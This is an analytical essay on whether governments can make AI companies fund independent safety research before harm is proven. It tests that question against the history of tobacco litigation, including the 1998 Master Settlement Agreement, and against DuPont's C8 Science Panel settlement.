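# Does compelled industry funding of research only follow proven harm and lawsuits? The tobacco case and an AI research levy

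## The argument and the distinctions it needs

Compelled industry funding of research is money that companies must pay toward scientific work under a law, a regulator's order or a legal settlement. The best-known American case is tobacco. In November 1998 the four largest US cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, many of which had sued to recover the public cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states in perpetuity and to finance a foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, according to the American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*. By then US health authorities had held for more than three decades that smoking causes lung cancer, and litigation had made damaging company documents public. For proposals to make AI companies fund research into the dangers of their products, the question is whether proven harm and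 lawsuits must come first.

### What an AI research levy would be

An AI research levy would charge frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the law would direct at least part of the proceeds to research those companies do not control. Taxes that return money to the sector they come from are common. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* cites the US gasoline tax, which pays for highways, and lists AI safety research among the things an AI tax could fund. The levy might also apply to hardware. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, should pay for safety research.

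People want a levy because it would give researchers outside AI companies a source of money that doesn't depend on a few donors' priorities or a developer's goodwill. Companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and their safety work focuses on testing and alignment before release more than on problems, such as bias, that show up in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate papers dominate safety and reliability research by total citations. Citations measure influence, so this is only indirect evidence that companies control the field. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the law professors Eyal and Arbel call investment in safety "anemic" compared with spending on capabilities. Outside the companies, many researchers depend on donations.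 Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025, more than twice as much as all the other listed funders combined. The next largest sum expected for 2026, $250 million, would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### The argument in four steps

No single author seems to set out the tobacco argument against an early AI levy in full. Its parts turn up in journalism, advocacy and public health research, and a reader has to assemble them. Put together, they run like this:

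1. US cigarette companies paid for research they did not control only after official scientific bodies had accepted that smoking kills, states had sued, and the companies' internal documents had become public.
2. The proof, the lawsuits and the documents caused the payment. Without them the companies would have gone on refusing, and no legislature or court would have forced them.
3. AI companies resemble cigarette companies in whatever respect made the proof, the lawsuits and the documents necessary.
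4. So nobody will make AI companies pay a research levy until AI has done comparable proven harm, or at least until the companies face serious liability.

The idea that lawsuits broke the tobacco industry's resistance is common. Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment*, compares Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI to the suits that almost every state brought against cigarette makers in the 1990s. But premise 2 also requires that nothing else would have worked. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, credit a mix of legislation, litigation and public accountability with reining in powerful industries, which leaves open how much litigation achieved by itself.

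Public health research gives the argument some support. In *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs*, Cohen, Zeller and colleagues compared four ways of getting research money from cigarette companies: a tax or license fee set by law, a court-ordered payment, voluntary gifts through an independent body, and voluntary gifts directly to universities. The methods that best protected the research were the hardest to bring about. This is evidence that compulsion is difficult, but it does not show that compulsion requires proof of harm and lawsuits first. Cohen and colleagues also point out that California has for many years funded research from a dedicated tobacco tax, which requires legislation but no settlement (though smokers may bear much of such a tax through higher prices).

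Premise 3 is the least developed. Jones and Sunderland argue that social media and AI companies copy the cigarette makers' handling of science by funding favorable research and discouraging critical research, and have an extra advantage because they hold the data outsiders would need. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the industries differ in a basic way, because cigarette executives cast doubt on the harm of their products, while AI companies talk at length about the future risks of theirs. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* concedes the difference and offers the cynical explanation that industry leaders stress the danger so that regulators will turn to them for the solution.

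Resolving that dispute would not settle premise 3, because two industries can court professors in the same way and still differ in how easily a legislature can tax them. The premise depends on the industries having similar political resistance, which the public warnings could weaken or strengthen. A company that has called its product dangerous will struggle to maintain that there is nothing to study, but it may also persuade lawmakers that it is already studying the problem.

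### Four terms

Compelled funding covers taxes, fees, regulators' orders and settlements. Settlements count because companies sign them under threat of a worse outcome in court and are then bound by the contract. Voluntary commitments do not count, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which Gan recalls, to give alignment research 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also proposes a voluntary scheme, a pooled fund to which companies might give 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In October 2023 Insurance Journal reported that leading AI researchers had called for companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. Even if a law required that share, it would not be a levy, because companies could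 spend the money in their own laboratories.

The distinction between compelled and voluntary funding matters because a voluntary donor can stop giving. Marion Nestle, a food studies professor at New York University, told Pacific Standard in *The Difficult Proposition of Getting Corporations Out of University Science* that a research levy has to be mandatory, since researchers who depend on donations must keep pleasing the sponsor.

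Research is independent when the companies paying for it do not decide its questions, staff or publication. Requiring companies to pay makes independence easier to arrange but does not guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues list seven tests of a program's integrity, including independent peer review, freedom to publish and a research agenda that the industry does not set. They warn that a legislative deal could still put industry representatives on the panel that oversees the program.

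Harm is proven when official scientific bodies accept that the product caused it. An allegation or a jury verdict is not enough. Mak reports that a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had intentionally designed their platforms to be addictive. Such a finding can cost a company a lot of money, but a jury is not a scientific body. The standard is high because the argument draws on tobacco, where the evidence met it.

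Liability pressure is the burden a company expects from present and future lawsuits, including legal fees, damages and disclosure. Because it depends on expectations, it can be high before any plaintiff has won. Disclosure adds to it because each side must hand over relevant internal documents during the stage of a lawsuit called discovery. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote published legal guidance that warns companies about employees who describe product dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can show the document to a jury. Companies would have little need for such advice if disclosure didn't hurt them. A change in the law can also raise the pressure. In AXRP's podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposes changing tort law so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that come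 close to catastrophe.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is something without which a result cannot occur. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are both necessary for human life. They are not sufficient, because a planet could have plenty of each and no people.

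The claim that compelled research funding "must wait" for proven harm and lawsuits means only that both are necessary. It could be true even if most industries that hurt people and end up in court never pay for research. The American Cancer Society notes that tobacco's Master Settlement Agreement did not specify how the states should spend their money. Decades of proven harm and dozens of state lawsuits therefore produced an enormous payment, most of which was not reserved for research.

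### Three claims that sound alike

People can use the tobacco comparison to support a claim about history, a general rule, or a piece of advice, and each needs different evidence.

The historical claim, which covers only cigarettes, is that proof of harm, lawsuits and disclosure came before the research money and caused it. Dates and court records can settle the order of events, but showing that the earlier events caused the funding takes more argument, because it depends on what would have happened without them.

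The general claim is that no government, in any industry, compels companies to fund independent research without proven harm or liability pressure. Even a well-documented history of one industry cannot establish this, and one clear exception in another industry is enough to refute it. A weaker claim, that such compulsion is rare, is compatible with a few exceptions, but it no longer says that proven harm or liability pressure must come first.

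The advice tells AI safety advocates to work on documenting harm or supporting lawsuits and to leave a levy for later. It depends on how likely a levy is to succeed and how much effort it would take, so it could be right even if the general claim is false, or wrong even if the claim is true. If the claim is false, a levy might be possible now but still be a worse use of an advocate's time than the alternatives. Early work on a levy might still be useful if the claim is true, because lawmakers who want to act after a disaster will need a bill that somebody has already drafted. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that tobacco norms sometimes shifted fast, so a funding model that is out of reach today may not stay so.

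Casper and colleagues give another reason to doubt the advice. They argue that holding regulation to a high standard of evidence can make the evidence harder to gather. If a levy comes only after someone has proved harm, it cannot fund the independent research that would prove it. How much this matters depends on what researchers can find without a levy. University scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s without a levy on cigarette makers to fund them. But they could study smokers without the companies' permission, whereas much AI research needs access to the models.

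All three claims also differ from the view that governments *ought* to wait for proof, which Casper and colleagues mainly attack. Someone can reject that standard and still predict that politicians will apply it. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is some evidence for the prediction. He wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". One veto of a bill that was mainly about safety duties is weak support for a rule about levies, but it does show that the demand for evidence can matter to the official who decides whether to sign a bill.

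### Sorting the cases

The two most important facts here about any past case of compelled research funding are whether official scientific bodies had already accepted the harm when the law, order or settlement took effect, and whether serious lawsuits were pending at that time. Serious lawsuits are those with an expected cost high enough to change what a company does. The table gives the view that most naturally fits each combination.

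| | Serious lawsuits pending | No serious lawsuits pending |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm proven** | Harm and lawsuits must come first | Governments can levy first, without waiting for the courts |
| **Harm not proven** | Lawsuits are enough without proof | Governments can levy first, as a precaution; or companies pay when they get something in return |

The 1998 tobacco settlement involved both proven harm and pending lawsuits, so it is compatible with every view in the table. Even if governments can impose a levy whenever they choose, a payment could still follow a scandal. Choosing between the views therefore requires cases from other industries as well as tobacco.

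Whether such a case is a counterexample depends on the version of the argument. If compulsion requires both proven harm and serious lawsuits, a case that lacked either one is a counterexample. If it requires only one of the two, as the "or at least" in step 4 allows, only a case that lacked both is a counterexample. A case that lacked both could mean that governments can simply impose a levy, or that companies accept one in return for something of value, such as quicker decisions from a regulator or protection from future suits. If the companies received nothing of value, the case favors the first explanation.

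The table contains only cases in which companies paid, so we can use it to test whether harm and lawsuits are necessary, but not to estimate how often they are enough. That estimate would also require data on industries that did proven harm, faced serious lawsuits, and never paid for independent research.

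## The case that harm and lawsuits must come first

The best argument that harm and lawsuits must come first is that each stage of the tobacco story depended on the one before. Plaintiffs had no case until scientists showed that smoking kills. Smokers then sued for almost four decades and lost, but one of those defeats left other lawyers with company documents and legal theories that the Supreme Court had not ruled out. State governments could use both when they sued to recover their own medical costs, and the companies could not argue in defense that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. On this account, a legislature that tried to skip a stage would have failed.

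### The evidence, 1950 to 1964

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Researchers suspected either tobacco or polluted air from car exhaust, coal fires and tarred roads. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) tested the tobacco explanation with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Doll and Hill both smoked, and when they began the study they thought tarred roads and car exhaust were the more likely cause, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*.

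Twenty London hospitals told them when cancer patients arrived. Four interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer and 709 patients who had other illnesses, pairing each cancer patient with someone of the same sex and age group. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly. Of the 649 men without cancer, 27 had not. The difference looks small because nearly every man in the study smoked, so the useful comparison is between the odds of being a smoker in each group:

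(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For an uncommon disease, this ratio is close to the relative risk, so male smokers were about 14 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer. Thun gives the same figure and explains that researchers in 1950 did not yet have the methods to calculate and interpret it. Lung cancer was also linked to how much the men smoked. Among male smokers, 26 percent of the cancer patients had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the others.

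The interviewers almost always knew which patients had cancer, and they might have exaggerated those patients' smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. The smoking histories they recorded for those 209 resembled those of the other patients without the disease. The cancer could not have caused the smoking either, because the patients had always started smoking before their symptoms began. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer.

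Wynder and Graham had published a similar American study a few months earlier. Of their 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3 percent were nonsmokers, compared with an estimated 14.6 percent of hospital patients of the same ages. Thun puts the relative risk in that study at nearly 7 and counts five case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1950. He thinks the results deserved a much faster response than they got. Most doctors and scientists smoked, the method was unfamiliar, and many readers took the findings as a reason to do more research. Over the following years, larger studies that tracked healthy people until some fell ill confirmed the link and added heart disease and stroke to the list of harms.

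In June 1957, Surgeon General Leroy Burney announced that, in the US Public Health Service's view, the evidence now indicated that smoking causes lung cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. His successor, Luther Terry, appointed a committee of ten experts to review the evidence. To make it harder for the industry to call the committee biased, Terry invited the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, to help nominate members, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on tobacco. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles.

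In January 1964, the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men", as quoted in *Blowing Smoke* from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. The committee called smoking only a probable cause in women, according to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. It estimated that average smokers had nine to ten times a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. But it described smoking as a habituation and declined to call nicotine addictive, so the companies could argue for another thirty years that smokers could stop whenever they liked.

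The report changed what people believed and, to a lesser degree, what the government did. The National Library of Medicine cites surveys in which the share of Americans who thought smoking caused cancer rose from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965 and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, but it did not make the companies pay for research. Those decades are hard to explain if proof of harm is enough by itself to bring about compelled funding, because an official scientific report had found smoking harmful, most of the public accepted that finding, and Congress was already legislating on cigarettes.

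### Why smokers lost

The U.S. Surgeon General's 2000 report, *Reducing Tobacco Use*, cites a count of 808 lawsuits by smokers and their families between 1954 and 1984. None of the plaintiffs or their lawyers received any money. Historians usually divide the litigation into three waves, beginning in 1954, 1983 and 1994. Smokers in the first two waves lost for somewhat different reasons.

In the 1950s and 1960s, plaintiffs suing tobacco companies struggled mainly to prove what the companies knew. To establish negligence, a plaintiff had to show that the manufacturer knew of enough danger that it should have warned customers or done more research, and no plaintiff had the internal papers to show this. Plaintiffs could instead claim breach of implied warranty, which makes a seller responsible for an unfit product even if nobody was careless. But courts held that manufacturers were liable only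 for foreseeable risks, and the companies could argue that nobody had foreseen cancer.

After warnings appeared on cigarette packs in 1966, the companies could argue that anyone who smoked had read the label and so had accepted the danger. Lawyers call this defense assumption of risk, and it often came with a claim of contributory negligence, meaning that the smoker's own carelessness had helped cause the injury. The companies went on denying in public that smoking was harmful while their lawyers told juries that smokers knew the risks. Juries tended to agree and blame the smoker. Defense lawyers also searched plaintiffs' private lives for other reckless or disreputable behavior and presented it at trial.

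Official proof that smoking was harmful led to the warning label, and the label made it harder for smokers to win lawsuits. This complicates a simple version of the argument, in which evidence of harm steadily builds up until the industry has to pay. A defender of the argument can accept this and say it shows why proof of harm also needs the right kind of lawsuit.

Causation was another obstacle for plaintiffs who alleged fraud. If smokers have ten times nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer, then about nine in ten lung cancers among smokers would not have happened without smoking, which helped a plaintiff show that cigarettes had made her ill. But to prove fraud, she also had to show that the company's lies had caused her illness, which meant persuading a jury that she would have quit, or never started, if the company had told the truth.

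Rose Cipollone's case ran into nearly all of these problems. She sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died the next year, but her family's lawyers continued the case. The two sides filed more than 100 motions, the trial lasted about four months, and in 1988 a jury awarded $400,000. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1969 federal law barred claims that the companies had failed to give adequate warnings in their advertising and promotions after that year. The family could still pursue other claims, including fraud, but their lawyers saw little chance of proving that the companies' conduct had caused her illness, and they withdrew five months after the ruling.

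According to the U.S. Surgeon General's report, the plaintiff's side spent about $650,000 on expenses and roughly $2.9 million worth of lawyers' and paralegals' time, so the jury's award would have covered about a ninth of the total even if it had been upheld. *Time* magazine estimated that the industry had spent at least $75 million on the defense. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a memo to colleagues that the company had won such cases by forcing its opponents to spend all their money. The companies also had a well-known policy of never settling, so a lawyer paid only out of winnings had to expect years of unpaid work.

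Even so, the *Cipollone* case helped later plaintiffs. The Supreme Court had specified which claims could still go forward, including fraud, conspiracy and defective design. The trial had also put some internal company documents on the record, and a related New Jersey case, *Haines*, produced more. The judge in that case found evidence that the industry had moved research likely to link smoking to disease into secret projects while publicizing research into other possible causes.

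### States sue for their own money

On May 23, 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco industry to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers, rather than suing on the smokers' behalf. "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes," he told the Los Angeles Times (1996), but it was paying about $100 million a year to care for residents who did. The newspaper described the suit as the first health-related one that any government agency had brought against the industry.

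The legal form of Mississippi's claim mattered a great deal. An insurer that pays for someone's injury can normally sue whoever caused it, but the defendant can use any defense that would have worked against the injured person. If Mississippi had sued this way, the companies could have blamed each smoker again. Moore argued instead that the companies had injured the state directly, because taxpayers were covering a cost that the companies had created and profited from. He brought the claim in a chancery court, where a judge decides without a jury.

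It also meant the state would not have to prove that a particular brand had harmed a particular patient. Moore planned to use statistics to estimate what share of the state's Medicaid spending came from smoking, then divide the bill among the companies by market share. This made the research that began in 1950 useful in court, because population studies are much better for estimating the share due to smoking than for explaining one person's cancer. The U.S. Surgeon General's report mentions one estimate that tobacco accounted for about 18 percent of all Medicaid costs.

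Few people expected Moore's lawsuit to succeed. Other attorneys general were unenthusiastic, Mississippi legislators warned him against wasting public money, and the governor went to court to stop him, according to Governing. In February 1995 the judge allowed the case to proceed and ruled that the companies could not use assumption of risk or contributory negligence as defenses. Tobacco stocks fell sharply when the state's supreme court later refused to block the trial, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms*. Investors were also reacting to a potentially damaging document that a lawyer in a Florida case had released at about the same time. Whichever mattered more, the expected cost of litigation had risen before any state had won a verdict.

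Minnesota and West Virginia also sued in 1994, and within three years 41 states had done so. The states had mixed results in court. A West Virginia judge dismissed eight of that state's ten claims, and a Florida judge dismissed 15 of 18. Less than a year after the Florida ruling, the companies agreed to pay Florida at least $11 billion over 25 years. They evidently cared more about what a jury might do with the surviving claims than about how many had survived.

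Florida also shows that legislators did not always wait for plaintiffs to win in court. In May 1994, the month Mississippi sued, Florida changed its law so that the state could rely on statistical proof and the companies could not use assumption of risk as a defense. The bill passed by a wide margin. Legislators later considered repealing it, but the governor promised to veto the repeal. The law made a lawsuit easier to win but did not impose a levy, so the case still supports the view that money came through litigation.

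The number of cases also mattered, because the industry's strategy of outspending its opponents depended on having few of them. Michael Pertschuk of the Advocacy Institute, an anti-smoking group, estimated that the companies were spending about $600 million a year on some 50 cases, or $12 million each. R.J. Reynolds alone had 68 cases pending in July 1995 and 448 in August 1997. Private lawyers had also organized, with 62 firms each pledging $100,000 a year to a nationwide suit for addicted smokers. An appeals court broke up that suit in 1996, and the lawyers began filing similar ones state by state.

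### What the documents added

Some of the tobacco industry's internal documents came out before the states sued. On February 25, 1994, David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in a public letter that there was mounting evidence that nicotine was addictive and that manufacturers controlled the amount in cigarettes. He relied mainly on a document from the Cipollone case. ABC broadcast a report on the same subject three days later. That spring someone leaked internal papers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to the press, and on April 14 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Mississippi sued less than six weeks later.

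A failed private lawsuit helped start the state lawsuits, which then forced the release of many more documents. This supports the view that litigation was necessary, but a regulator, journalists and a leaker also did some of what its supporters credit to the courts.

The best-known Brown & Williamson paper is a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it, as PBS recounts. This was before the Surgeon General's committee decided that smoking was a habituation rather than an addiction. Other papers indicated that the company had studied nicotine for years and held back findings about addiction and disease, and that its lawyers had helped manage the research. Documents from several companies showed that by the 1960s their own laboratories had found that cigarette tar causes cancer in animals.

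Earlier plaintiffs had lost because they lacked the kind of evidence in these papers. In the 1950s they could not prove what the companies knew, but later plaintiffs could cite the companies' memos. Juries had accepted that smokers freely chose to smoke, but this was harder to believe when a company had deceived them about a drug it thought addictive. The companies had always said that the science was unsettled, although research in their own laboratories had helped to settle it.

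The documents also show why it matters who controls research money. In 1954 the cigarette makers publicly promised to investigate the dangers of smoking objectively, and they funded outside scientists through the Council for Tobacco Research. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's report, the council's findings went through the industry's lawyers, which could let the companies claim legal privilege over them and choose which to release. By the 1990s the industry had funded science for forty years, and none of that work met the standard of independent research.

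The largest collection of documents came from the lawsuit that Minnesota brought with the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield. The documents began to reach the public in 1997, first hundreds and eventually millions. The trial lasted three months, and the companies settled on May 8, 1998, during closing arguments. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion, proportionally much more than Mississippi, Florida or Texas had won. They also agreed to shut down the Council for Tobacco Research and keep the documents open to the public for ten years.

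The documents probably helped Minnesota get the larger sum, but it was also the only one of the four states to come so close to a verdict, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The Minnesota documents account for little or none of the first settlements, because Mississippi settled in July 1997 and Florida in August, when the documents were only starting to come out. The companies had other reasons to worry by then. In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, had admitted that nicotine was addictive and that the industry had targeted minors, and had given incriminating documents to the states.

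Smokers who sued on their own still had difficulty winning, even though the documents improved their odds. In 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a former air traffic controller with cancer, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had sued too late.

Many politicians also stopped taking the tobacco industry's contributions in the late 1990s, largely because of what the lawsuits had revealed. This political effect could matter more for a levy than anything that happened at trial, because a levy needs votes in a legislature rather than a verdict.

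### What the companies paid for

The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 ended the remaining state suits. The American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* puts the expected payments to the states at $206 billion over the first 25 years. Separately, the *Master Settlement Agreement* required $25 million a year for ten years for the general work of the foundation now called the Truth Initiative, and another $1.45 billion over five years for public education and advertising about tobacco.

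One of the foundation's tasks was to commission studies and fund research on a narrow question, what leads young people to smoke or abuse other substances, and to publish the results. The companies had no say in this. Organizations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators chose six of the foundation's eleven directors, and those six chose the other five, mostly for their expertise in medicine, child psychology or public health. On paper, this arrangement easily meets the definition of independent research.

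The amounts available for research were small. The education money could not go to research, so research had to share the $250 million in general payments with the foundation's other programs. Even the full $250 million would have equaled only about 0.12 percent of what the companies expected to pay the states. The contract also forbade the companies from conspiring to suppress research on smoking and health, but stated that they had no duty to conduct any.

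Everything in the story so far explains why the companies paid the states. It does much less to explain why some of the money went to research. The contract attributes the foundation to the states' belief that public education and study would serve the goals of the settlement. The attorneys general, in other words, asked for it. They could have left it out and still had their $206 billion, and with different priorities they might have asked for a great deal more. (A year earlier, flight attendants who had breathed passengers' smoke had settled a class action for $300 million, all of it for a medical research foundation.)

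Congress provided a steadier source of research money. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Philip Morris supported, gave the FDA authority over tobacco products and required manufacturers and importers to pay the agency user fees. The FDA has used part of that revenue to fund research, including work at universities. The fees did not come from a court order or a settlement, but litigation did influence the law. The U.S. Surgeon General's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, from 2014, traces some of the Act's language to a 1998 bill that grew out of a failed national deal between the states and the industry.

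### Forty-eight years or four

How long the companies held out depends on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Year | Years until the 1998 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Major case-control studies | 1950 | 48 |
| First wave of smokers' lawsuits | 1954 | 44 |
| Public Health Service accepts the link to lung cancer | 1957 | 41 |
| Surgeon General's committee reports | 1964 | 34 |
| First state lawsuit | 1994 | 4 |

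Some people credit litigation mainly because of the contrast between the last two rows. For thirty years after the committee's report, the harm was officially recognized, yet the companies paid no state for it. Then the states sued, and about four and a half years after the first suit, the companies had agreed to pay all of them. The evidence on lung cancer was about as strong in 1993 as in 1994, so something new must explain the timing, and the state lawsuits were new.

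That argument about timing is reasonable, but it supports less than it seems to. Smokers were suing long before 1994. Counted from their first suits, litigation took 44 years, longer than the delay after the committee's report. People who cite tobacco today often count this way. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that the tobacco settlement had taken four decades of litigation. The kind of lawsuit changed in 1994, when the plaintiffs were governments that had documents and a claim the old defenses could not defeat. The tobacco case suggests that hundreds of lawsuits can put almost no liability pressure on an industry.

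The short delay also doesn't show that evidence mattered less, because the last event in any sequence is the closest to the result. The states' claims for damages depended on estimates of how much illness smoking caused, and those estimates came from the previous four decades of research. If the states had sued in 1954, when the science was still in dispute, they would have had no reliable way to calculate what the companies owed them.

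People who think governments can impose a levy before harm is proven and lawsuits are filed object to the table's end date. The table measures the time until a settlement with the states, but the question is about compelled research funding. In 1988, California's voters approved a cigarette tax that set money aside for research. That was 24 years after the 1964 report and six years before any state sued, so the state lawsuits had nothing to do with it. If the end date is instead 2009, when Congress imposed user fees on the whole industry, the delay was 45 years after the report and 15 years after the first state suit, which makes litigation look much slower.

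Others see the settlement as a purchase. The Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* notes that the states gave up future claims against the companies, which was worth a lot to an industry facing dozens of trials. On this view, the lawsuits mattered because they gave the states something to sell. Tobacco funding may still have depended on litigation, but this view suggests that a government with something else to offer might not need lawsuits.

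Scholars also disagree about how much litigation achieved more generally. Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, credits public information, clean-air rules and taxes more than litigation for the decline in smoking. Smoking rates can fall without anybody paying for research, so this does not directly answer the claim about research funding. It does show that governments could act against the industry without going to court.

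We cannot infer from the delays what would have happened if Congress had voted on a research charge in 1965, alongside the warning labels. The industry might have defeated it easily, because the companies were rich and popular with legislators, and their internal documents were still secret. But a long wait before one event is weak evidence that nothing else could have caused it sooner, and experts on tobacco have made this kind of mistake before. In 1993, after nearly forty years in which smokers had won nothing, the legal scholar Rabin wrote that tobacco illustrated the limits of tort law. Another legal scholar, Schwartz, concluded that year that lawsuits would not play a major role in smoking policy in the 1990s, but Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994.

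## The case that lawsuits are enough without proof

The states that sued cigarette makers could rely on four decades of research showing that smoking kills. But when the chemical company DuPont agreed in 2004 to pay for research into one of its chemicals, few scientists had studied what it did to people. This supports the view that compelled research funding depends on liability pressure rather than proof of harm. On this view, a company pays once it expects fighting a lawsuit to cost more than settling, which can happen while the science is still uncertain. Proof can come later, sometimes from research that the settlement funds.

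### DuPont and the C8 Science Panel

From the 1950s, DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It released C8 into the air, landfills and the Ohio River. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022), the company learned in the 1960s that C8 was toxic to animals and by the late 1980s privately considered it a possible human carcinogen.

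The litigation began with a local family that had sold farmland to DuPont in 1984. The company dumped waste there, and the family blamed it for their own illnesses and the deaths of almost 300 cattle (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009, *The C8 Health Project*). DuPont settled with the family confidentially in 2001. By then, documents DuPont had handed over during discovery in a 1998 case had revealed the contamination. Other residents sued in August 2001, and a West Virginia court allowed them to represent a class of nearly 80,000 people whose drinking water contained C8. In November 2004, before any trial, DuPont agreed to a $107 million settlement.

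The evidence that C8 harmed people was thin at that point. Most human studies had looked at male factory workers, and Frisbee and colleagues describe those studies' findings as inconsistent. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was still deciding whether to classify C8 as a likely human carcinogen. The Sixth Circuit later wrote that evidence had confirmed by the early 2000s that C8 caused several diseases in these communities. But the judges wrote this a decade after the research was finished, and the scientists who did the research remember having little to start from. DuPont's documents and the animal studies gave good reason to suspect that C8 harmed people, but they did not prove it.

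The two sides therefore agreed on a procedure for finding out. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Evidentiary Motions Order No. 9* (2016) explains how it worked:

1. DuPont and the residents' representatives jointly chose three independent epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel. DuPont paid for the study, which cost more than $20 million.
2. The residents put their injury claims on hold until the panel had finished, which took seven years.
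3. For each disease, the panel decided whether there was a "probable link", meaning that a link between C8 and the disease among class members was more likely than not.
4. If the panel found a probable link, DuPont could no longer dispute in court that C8 can cause the disease, which lawyers call general causation. It could still argue that something else had made a particular person ill, which is a dispute about specific causation.
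5. If the panel found no probable link, class members could never sue DuPont over that disease, even if later research discovered one.

The panel's data came from a health survey that a separate company, Brookmar, ran in 2005 and 2006. Participants had to document at least 12 months of exposure at home, work or school to water containing at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8. They received $150 for completing a questionnaire and $250 for giving blood. The class had voted to make the cash award depend on a medical examination, so up to about $27.6 million in compensation also helped recruit people for research. In 13 months 69,030 people enrolled, and their typical blood level of C8 was about six times the national figure.

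David Savitz, one of the three epidemiologists, said in *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp 2012) that the panel had expected to rely on the survey and earlier publications. It found so few human studies that it had to do its own. *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population* (2013) reports that the panel conducted 11 studies over five years and interviewed 32,712 of the adults again. On high blood pressure in pregnancy, for example, the panel considered six studies, five of them by its members and their collaborators. Savitz said each study had weaknesses but together they showed a real signal.

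By the end of 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and pregnancy-induced hypertension, including preeclampsia. It found no probable link to more than 40 others.

The research was independent in most respects. DuPont could veto a panelist but could not appoint one alone, and the panel designed its own studies and published them in scientific journals. The main limit on its independence was that the two sides' lawyers had set the central question in a contract.

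### What the findings cost DuPont

About 3,500 people with one of the six conditions sued. The jury in the first trial, a case DuPont had chosen, awarded the plaintiff $1.6 million. The second jury awarded $5.6 million, and the third at least $2 million. In February 2017 DuPont announced that it would settle about 3,550 lawsuits for $670.7 million, an average of about $189,000 each (DuPont 2017). Its former subsidiary Chemours was to pay half of the total. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In 2021 DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay another $83 million for about 95 remaining cases. The original settlement also required DuPont to spend up to $235 million on medical monitoring once the panel had found a link.

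A probable link did not guarantee that a plaintiff would win. In 2020 one jury awarded $40 million to Travis Abbott, who had survived testicular cancer twice, but could not agree on another plaintiff's claim over kidney cancer.

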